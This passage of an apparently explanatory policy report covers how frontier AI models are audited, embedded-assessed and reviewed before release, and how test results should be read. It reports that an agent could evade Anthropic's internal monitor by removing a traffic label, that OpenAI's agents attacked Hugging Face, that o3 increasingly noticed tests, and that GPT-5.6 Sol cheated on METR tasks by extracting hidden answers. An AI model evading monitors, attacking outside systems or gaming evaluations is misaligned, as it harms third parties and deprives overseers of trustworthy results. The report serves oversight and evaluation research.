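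| Level | Main evidence | Example of a claim | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months of queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides |
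| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of work with grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and safety decisions, and interviews across several teams | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years of continuous monitoring, white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring systems, or deception involving several parties |
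| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous verification using tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The biggest practical change is between the first two levels. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases its conclusions on direct evidence, and it checks that the model it examines is the one the company deploys. Both levels assume that the company is not actively trying to deceive anyone. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a party that expects cheating, such as a rival country checking compliance with an agreement.

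Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Neither level was feasible in January 2026, and they thought both could be feasible in 2027 only if significant investment began soon.

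These levels would help readers interpret the audits that companies promised in the White House Accord. Because there are no technical standards to meet, a company could apparently satisfy the Accord with an AAL-1 audit that reveals very little about the models the company uses internally.

### What CAISI's agreements allow

Under its agreements with developers, CAISI can test versions of models with reduced safeguards and can work in classified settings, where testers can use secret information. These two terms don't specify how much of a model's internal workings CAISI can examine.

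Testers who can only query a model have black-box access, even if its safeguards have been reduced. Testing in a classified setting protects secrets on both sides but doesn't by itself give testers access to the training data or the model's activations.

The evidence is better on what CAISI has seen of developers' safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their classifiers, the classifiers' scores, details of how the safeguards fitted together, and lists of known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of Access Level 2.

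### Working inside the company

Even white-box access to a model would not show a tester how the developer uses it. A company may have thousands of AI agents writing code and running experiments on its own systems, and the danger depends on what those agents can access and whether anyone monitors them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with similar access to live systems, documents and staff as employees who do comparable work.

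METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and METR found that an agent could have avoided monitoring by changing a single setting, which removed the label. METR also found that the system did not monitor some agents launched by other agents, and that simple jailbreaks worked very well against the monitor. METR said the labelling flaw was "highly non-obvious" without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

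The second was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, which shows how limited inside access can be. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data. They had to review about 1,300 transcripts and a huge number of messages, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

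In the embedded-assessment paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls that limit what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended throughout training. Assessing the third area requires access to checkpoints, because bad behaviour can appear during training and no longer be visible in the finished model. The paper cites research on OpenAI's o3, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training.

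As far as the authors knew, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of security controls and permissions. This is a serious gap after a summer in which sandboxes failed at several organisations. An embedded assessor could tell a capable model to try to escape from a developer's real sandbox, then check whether the developer noticed.

Under the proposal, assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would get any relevant information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. Developers could remove sensitive details from reports, but not findings just because they disliked them. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

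### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. He promised the team desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic and Accenture already had a commercial partnership. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, as an evaluator.

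According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the researchers have offices, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

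Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish without the company's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four groups, each with a specific job:

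- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, evaluations and internal use among the areas it will cover.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine checkpoints and monitoring records. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitors again.
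- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's work may come closest to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

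Restrictions on Apollo's access make its arrangement with OpenAI very different from ordinary employment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will get relevant code, training data and reasoning traces, and can query checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering.

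Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee would have trouble reporting a problem through Apollo without management knowing.

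Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers may not learn what the missing information is.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning the pledge.

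The critics are right about the pledge, since employees do not normally need approval for each colleague they talk to. The programme is still a large change from testing through an interface. As of January, no developer appeared to have given outsiders more than basic information about training data, but OpenAI has now agreed to show Apollo some of its training data.

### Developers' objections and the replies

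Developers worry most about model theft, and deeper access increases the risk. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and someone with access to activations and gradients might be able to recover some of its parameters.

Developers already keep the weights on their own servers for black-box tests, and could do the same for some white-box methods. But thieves could steal the testers' access keys, so Charnock and colleagues argue in a later paper that company laptops and secure rooms are safer for the most sensitive work. Anthropic now provides METR with laptops and offices, and OpenAI's protocols include a secure environment on its premises.

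Privacy-preserving tools could eventually protect both developers and testers. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a test without showing the model to the tester or the test questions to the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, are further from practical use. Both tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them for frontier models.

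Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators remember what they see. An evaluator who works with several developers might carry one company's methods to another without meaning to. Companies can limit each person's access to what the job requires, use nondisclosure agreements and make evaluators wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols include such cooling-off periods. An evaluator under these restrictions might pose less risk than an employee who can leave for a rival immediately.

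Nondisclosure agreements are already common in AI evaluations, but they can hide embarrassing findings as well as trade secrets. Anthropic's short list of permitted removals is a better compromise than a general duty of silence. Tiered access also helps, since a group that tests only biological safeguards doesn't need to see everything METR sees. Anthropic has used its tiers for less than two months, too short a time to know whether it and METR will agree about removals when a finding is seriously damaging.

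Information can also leak through the courts. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. An AI developer might fear that an evaluator's notes would also end up as evidence. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the company about a legal demand and ask a court to keep the material confidential, but the court may refuse. While assessments remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by declining them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say that developers will largely have to accept it, because an assessment that could never turn up anything embarrassing would provide no assurance.

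The last objection is that outsiders take up staff time, because someone has to vet them, set up their accounts, supervise them and answer their questions. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work, as they do in other industries, but the time needed is hard to predict. OpenAI planned for two days of on-site work after the Hugging Face attack, but the investigators needed six. That was still a small burden compared with the attack, which OpenAI said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

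## How long should a review take, and when should it start?

About four weeks is long enough for testers to run existing tests, tell the developer what they found and check one round of fixes, but too short to build new tests or deal with a serious surprise. The June 2026 order allows the US government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it, so the public may wait longer. Outside testers of some models in 2025 had a week or less. The starting date also matters, because a developer may have used a model internally for weeks or months before any outsider tests it.

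### How the US limit became 30 days

The draft order gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China, according to CyberScoop. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly lobbied against the draft overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

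Some industry officials had wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a "minor win" for the tech industry and thought the rest of the order was largely unchanged. The order doesn't explain the choice of 30 days, which looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take.

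Security specialists disagreed about how much a 30-day review could achieve. In SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, Klaas Meinke of the security firm Hadrian argued that 30 days was enough because the risks fall into known categories and the tests are fairly straightforward once a framework exists. Diana Kelley of Noma Security thought that even a 90-day review would be only one checkpoint, because the risks change after release as companies connect a model to their data and tools.

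Meinke is probably right about tests that already exist. But UK AISI still has no reliable way to find kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier model has shown, and nobody can say how many days it would take to find them.

### What happens before and after the 30 days

The 30 days in the signed order and the 90 days in the draft both count back from the planned release of a covered model to trusted partners, who get it before the public. Press accounts are often unclear about this. SC Media described a review within 30 days of public release, and CyberScoop described the draft's 90 days as running before public release. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* used the vaguer phrase "wider release".

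The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues pointed out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a narrower release, to partners, follows the government's access period. The order doesn't limit how long this release lasts. If the government used its full 30 days and partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could also agree to a much shorter review.

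Under the order the White House published, deciding whether a model is covered is a separate step from giving officials access to it, so a developer may have to spend time on the first step before the 30 days begin. The August 2026 framework may deal with this, but its text is secret.

De Mooy argued that the handling of GPT-5.6 had left undefined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens if it runs out. She wanted a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The American AI Security Act would also let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

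A fair rule would start the review period when the model passes a short, agreed list of checks, and give testers a fixed number of days to run those checks. If the period started on delivery, testers who received a model on Monday but couldn't get it working until Friday would lose most of a week through no fault of their own. If it started only when testers said they were ready, a slow agency could hold up a launch indefinitely.

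### How long testers have had in practice

Anthropic gave Apollo Research and UK AISI a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. Across the industry, evaluators have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

UK AISI had longer to test OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, starting about two months before ChatGPT Agent launched in July 2025. But it focused on one set of safeguards, which OpenAI was still building.

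The public dates for GPT-6 Astra give only a rough idea of how long its review took. OpenAI released the model four weeks after concluding that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Any outside tests prompted by this conclusion had to fit into those four weeks, although testers may have had some access earlier. Reviews under the August 2026 framework can stay secret, so their length is harder to establish.

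Charnock and colleagues concluded that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use public benchmarks, shared tools and basic prompting, but they usually lack the time to design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. This assumes the same number of staff for reviews of any length, so a larger team could probably do some of the extra work sooner.

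The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. A tester with one week has a quarter of that time. The European figure is a minimum for testing, while the American limit of 30 days, which contains 20 to 22 weekdays, is a maximum for the government's access and may also have to cover setting up the model and checking fixes.

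### What fits into 30 days?

The later steps of a review depend on the earlier ones. Testers first need a working model in a sandbox they have checked. They then settle the prompts, tools and token budgets on a small sample of tasks before the main runs. Experts have to wait for the model's answers before grading them, and the developer can't fix a problem until someone has found it.

The schedule below is an illustration, not one that any institute has published. It assumes that the two sides have already agreed on the scope, signed their contracts and built the tasks.

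| Step | Days | What must come first | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup and sandbox checks | 1–3 | Delivery of the model | Briefing the expert graders |
| Elicitation | 4–8 | A working sandbox | Attacks on the safeguards |
| Capability and propensity runs | 9–16 | Settled prompts, tools and budgets | Attacks on the safeguards, grading of early runs |
| Attacks on the safeguards | 4–19 | A version with its protections on | Elicitation, runs and grading |
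| Expert grading and reading of transcripts | 10–19 | The first finished runs | Later runs |
| Fixes by the developer | 20–25 | Findings from the tests | Drafting the report |
| Retesting | 26–29 | A repaired version | Drafting the report |
| Final report | 30 | Results of the retest | Nothing |

Money speeds up the test runs more than other parts of a review. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours, so 11 runs of that length would take almost 20 days one after another. With enough computers, testers could do all 11 at once in about two days. Separate teams can also test hacking, biology and safeguards at the same time.

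Other steps are hard to speed up by buying more computers. A specialist needs time to judge a long answer about a laboratory procedure, and retesting can't start until the problem is fixed. Zero Energy took five months to build, so anything comparable has to be ready before the model arrives.

The steps would overlap more than the table shows. Testers should report a serious flaw in the safeguards immediately, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, and the developer could start fixing it in the second week. The six days allowed for fixes are a guess. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent's two security flaws within one business day, but strengthening its biological safeguards took repeated rounds over several months.

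The schedule has no spare time. If a broken test environment delayed the main runs by a week, grading would finish on day 26. The developer and testers would then have four days for fixes, retesting and the final report.

On the same assumptions, a 14-day review would have only six days left after setup and elicitation. Testers could do some runs, grade them quickly and write a short report, but they couldn't check any fixes. A 90-day review would have time for seven ten-day rounds of fixing and retesting. Few models would need seven, so most of the extra time would be useful only if testers found something serious in the first round.

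### The costs of waiting

During a review, a developer loses sales on a product it has already paid to build, and its customers have to wait. Levi and colleagues advised companies expecting new frontier models to prepare for delays. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* described the effect on suppliers' product plans as a key question for business technology managers.

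A known delay is easier to plan around than a sudden withdrawal. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that export controls on Anthropic's models began on 12 June. When they did, customers lost products they were already using. Nobody knows whether a longer review would have found the jailbreak before launch, but if it had, Anthropic might have been able to fix it without taking the models away from anyone.

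Rivals can also catch up during a review. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. A 30-day delay is about a quarter of that gap, and a 90-day delay is about three quarters. This helps explain why companies fought so hard over the length of the review.

The comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat. A developer can keep working on its next model during the review, and rivals can't study or imitate a model they can't use. If every leading American developer faces a similar wait, the review may not change which of them is ahead. This reasoning doesn't apply to foreign developers, or to open-weight models, which the framework excludes, according to Axios.

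A hospital or software company can use a strong hacking model to find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals get similar tools. A delay between the partners' access and the public release therefore helps defenders who are partners. But the government's 30-day review happens before the partners get the model, so they have to wait too. Extending the review to 90 days could have made the organisations that Trump's order was meant to protect wait another two months for a useful tool.

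### The costs of haste

The most obvious danger of a short review is that rushed testers fail to elicit an ability, so the developer releases the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

A rushed review can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Charnock and colleagues pointed out that testers with more time can repeat surprising results and put them in context, which reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers. If a developer pushes for a very short review, reviewers who don't trust their results may ask for restrictions just to be safe.

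Even a correct finding is of limited use if it comes on the last day. A developer that has already announced a launch date and promised customers access will be tempted to release the model with a warning or a quick filter and postpone the proper fix.

Together, these drawbacks support a period of about 30 days for routine reviews, with an extension when testers identify a specific unresolved problem. The case for a routine 90 days is weak because much of that time would pass after the main results were in, while each extra week would still set back the developer and the defenders about as much as the week before. A flat limit of 14 days is worse for a model with major new abilities, because it leaves no time for the repairs that make testing before release worthwhile.

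### Several governments, one model

Reviews take much longer if each country waits for another to finish. Before Trump rejected the 90-day draft, there were already questions about whether companies could share a model with allied governments while American officials had it, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

By September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first and described this as its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, but the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

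If the American review took 30 days and UK AISI then took 20 business days, the two would last about 58 days. Running them at the same time would cut that to 30 days. Testing in sequence lets the second group concentrate on whatever the first one missed, but it also creates pressure to launch before the second group has finished.

In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described this as a reversal of the policy by Washington. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident that access would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement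 is permanent.

### An early version or a nearly finished one?

In August, the White House encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Testing close to release makes the results more relevant to what customers will use. UK AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview that an early checkpoint can be much worse at hacking than a later one.

Testing a model when it is nearly finished leaves little time for changes. If testers find a dangerous skill, removing it may require more training, which could take longer than the rest of the review. The developer is more likely to add a filter, because it can do that before the launch date.

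If testing starts early, the developer can still change how it trains the model, but the results may soon be out of date. Charnock and colleagues warned that changes made over 20 business days could leave the tested version too different from the one released.

Testing twice would avoid much of this trade-off. Testers could spend a few days with an early checkpoint to see which abilities were improving quickly and prepare harder tasks, then spend most of the 30 days on the near-final version. The June 2026 order leaves room for this, since developers can ask officials about models still under development. But companies would have to expose their models for longer, and might reasonably worry that officials would judge a finished product by the faults of an early version.

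### Models in use before release

A review timed to a model's release can start too late to prevent harm from internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of an unreleased model in its own work. The model may write code, run experiments or take part in tests on the company's systems long before any partner gets access to it. If it behaves badly, the harm can spread beyond the company.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking an internal evaluation, so a review that began 30 days before a planned release would not necessarily have caught the problem.

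The August 2026 framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the government's review. The limit could reduce the risk of theft and keep the developer from changing the model while officials test it. But it is oddly timed as a protection against the dangers of internal use, because employees may have already worked with the model freely for months. They would then face restrictions in the last few weeks before release, when they need the model to prepare the launch and fix problems.

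The restriction could also slow the review. A developer needs people who can reproduce the testers' findings, change the safeguards and check the results. The public accounts don't say whether those employees are exempt. If they aren't, very little would get done on days 20 to 25 of the illustrative schedule.

For internal use, a review would be better timed to start when a company first gives a model substantial access to its systems. At that point the company could check its sandbox, limit the model's permissions and tell an outside assessor that a new model was in use. It wouldn't need to stop all work for 30 days. METR's embedded work at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests how outsiders could monitor this stage, although so far such work depends on each company's agreement.

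### Which updates need a new review?

Developers keep changing models after release by training them further, giving them new tools and adjusting their safeguards. A rule that required 30 more days of review after every change would prevent developers from fixing urgent problems quickly.

A rule based on version numbers would be easy to apply but unreliable. GPT-6.2 Astra sounds like a small update to GPT-6 Astra, yet its median run on Zero Energy took 64% less time. Training computation is also a poor guide. De Mooy noted that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change a model's abilities with relatively little computation, and she wanted reviewers to look for important changes made after the original training.

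Developers could instead run a short, fixed set of tests on every significant update and share the results with the reviewers. A clear increase in a dangerous ability would lead to a new review of that area.

Some changes should lead to new tests even if the model itself stays the same:

- The developer gives it new tools or permissions, such as control of a user's computer.
- The developer weakens or removes a safeguard.
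- The developer offers it to a much wider group of users than testers had assumed.
- A serious incident or a new jailbreak casts doubt on the earlier results.

Developers should immediately release fixes that only strengthen the safeguards, with testing afterwards. They should still report these fixes, because a filter added to block one jailbreak can have flaws of its own.

Frequent releases make long reviews difficult. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a 90-day pre-release review of GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to begin before GPT-6 Astra was released.

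### Fixed periods, risk and stages

A fixed review period is the simplest arrangement. Developers can plan for it, and agencies know how many staff they need. But it allows the same time for a small update as for a model that is newly able to break into well-defended networks. It also may not provide certainty if missing the deadline has no consequences.

Matching the length of a review to the model's risk makes better use of the testers' time. An update with no sign of new abilities might need a week, an ordinary new model 30 days, and a model with a large jump in ability longer. But somebody has to estimate the risk before the full tests, and a developer has an incentive to describe its model as a minor update. Reviewers therefore need their own short screening test and the power to ask for more time.

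In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few organisations first and widens access in steps if nothing goes wrong. Testers can keep working during the early stages, and the first organisations may find problems that don't appear in a sandbox. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 this way and approved access customer by customer.

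Officials who approve customers individually have a lot of control over who benefits from a new model. A short restriction can also turn into a long one if there are no published conditions for moving to the next stage. De Mooy proposed that every review end with written reasons and one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Developers would then know what they had to do to move from limited to general release.

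Continuous testing starts during development and continues after release. It handles internal use and later updates best, and testers can add new methods as they invent them. CAISI's May 2026 agreements already allow further tests after deployment (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). But continuous testing requires permanent staff and steady access, and it can't replace a review before launch.

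The most sensible timetable combines these methods. Testers would start with an early checkpoint, then review the near-final model for about 30 days, extending the review only for a stated reason. Partners would get access before the public, and short tests would continue after each significant update. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testers would have to do more of their testing beforehand.

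The American rules could change soon. On 4 October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton said the group was considering mandatory incident reports from developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Officials could use such reports to identify when a model that has already passed its review needs another one.

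## What does a test result show?

A success shows that a model can do something under the conditions of the test. A failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the testers may have allowed too few attempts or given the model poor tools. With only ten attempts, luck has a large effect on the result. The choice of how to score attempts in which the model cheats can change an estimate more than twentyfold. Many models recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do. Because a result applies to one version of a model, developers and outside researchers have to keep looking for problems after release.

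### Why failures are harder to interpret

A model that takes over a practice network has the skills to take over that network, but testers shouldn't conclude much more than that. UK AISI limited its conclusion in this way when it called Claude Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks. Testers also have to rule out cheating and check that the model didn't see the answers during training.

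A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that weak elicitation hid it, which Charnock and colleagues call a false negative.

A model's failure on a test is more reassuring when the test was more likely to reveal the ability. Suppose testers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. If their test would reveal the ability 40% of the time when the model has it, a failure lowers that chance only to about 38%. With a detection rate of 95%, the chance falls to about 5%. Testers rarely know these rates, but they can check whether extra effort still raises the score.

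### Bigger budgets and more attempts

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a model can score higher when testers let it use more tokens. The institute estimated the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Models solved around 8% of the tasks in the institute's narrow cyber suite only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens.

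Low token limits hide a model's ability on the hardest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person would need. A task that takes a person one minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. UK AISI has checked this relationship only for hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a lot.

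The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Across models released over the previous year, measured hacking ability rose about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This required no particular technical skill from the person running the model, so a criminal with enough money could do the same. As tokens get cheaper, an attack that costs too much when a model is released may become affordable later.

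Larger compute budgets raise test scores more in some fields than in others. In McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues' *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), six models attempted each task five times under each of two feedback rules. Larger budgets added about 12 percentage points to scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. They added almost nothing on HealthBench, a medical test. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

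Letting a model submit several answers raised scores on all five main benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Repeated attempts therefore probably help more with hacking than with biology, because a hacker can usually see immediately whether an attack has worked, while someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days to find out.

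McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer from models that received no feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. A user who can't tell which of ten answers is right wouldn't get the full benefit of the extra answers.

UK AISI recommends reporting scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising when the testers stop, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, a failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability, although different tools might still raise the score.

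### What ten attempts can establish

Testers can calculate how much of a result might be luck. For a success rate, a common method is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the model's true rate. If p is the share of attempts that succeeded and n is the number of attempts, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

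When every attempt fails, a simpler calculation gives an upper bound on the model's true success rate. If that rate is r, the chance of failing n independent attempts in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper bound, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the chance of n failures in a row would be below 5%.

| Result | Plausible range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 attempts | About 11% to 60% |
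| 6 successes in 10 attempts | About 31% to 83% |
| No success in 10 attempts | Up to about 26% |
| No success in 100 attempts | Up to about 3% |

The first two rows show UK AISI's results on The Last Ones for an earlier and a later copy of Mythos Preview. The intervals overlap a lot. If the two copies were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded in total, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. The later copy also completed a second network that the earlier one had failed to complete, so it probably was better, but these twenty attempts are weak evidence of that. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

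Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do something, since a model that succeeds on a quarter of attempts would still fail all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. A hundred failures are much better evidence, but they don't rule out a 3% success rate. At that rate, if 10,000 people each tried the same attack once, about 300 would succeed.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and they account only for chance. If a tool in the sandbox is broken, the model could fail a thousand times and the upper bound would be very low, even though the test had not measured what the model can do.

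Uncertainty causes particular trouble when a safety rule depends on a fixed threshold. Under one of Anthropic's rules, the threshold is AI doubling the pace of the company's AI research and development. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objected that the company couldn't rule it out, which is correct because the interval includes 2. The estimate can't settle the question unless the rule also specifies what to do in such cases. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said a day after the model's release that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

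### How the treatment of cheating changed an estimate

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same test. Time horizon here means how long a software task can be, in human working time, for the model to have a 50% chance of completing it.

The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software.

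| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both.

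Each rule has a different weakness. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and METR had few long tasks to begin with. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, only 31 of the 228 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more.

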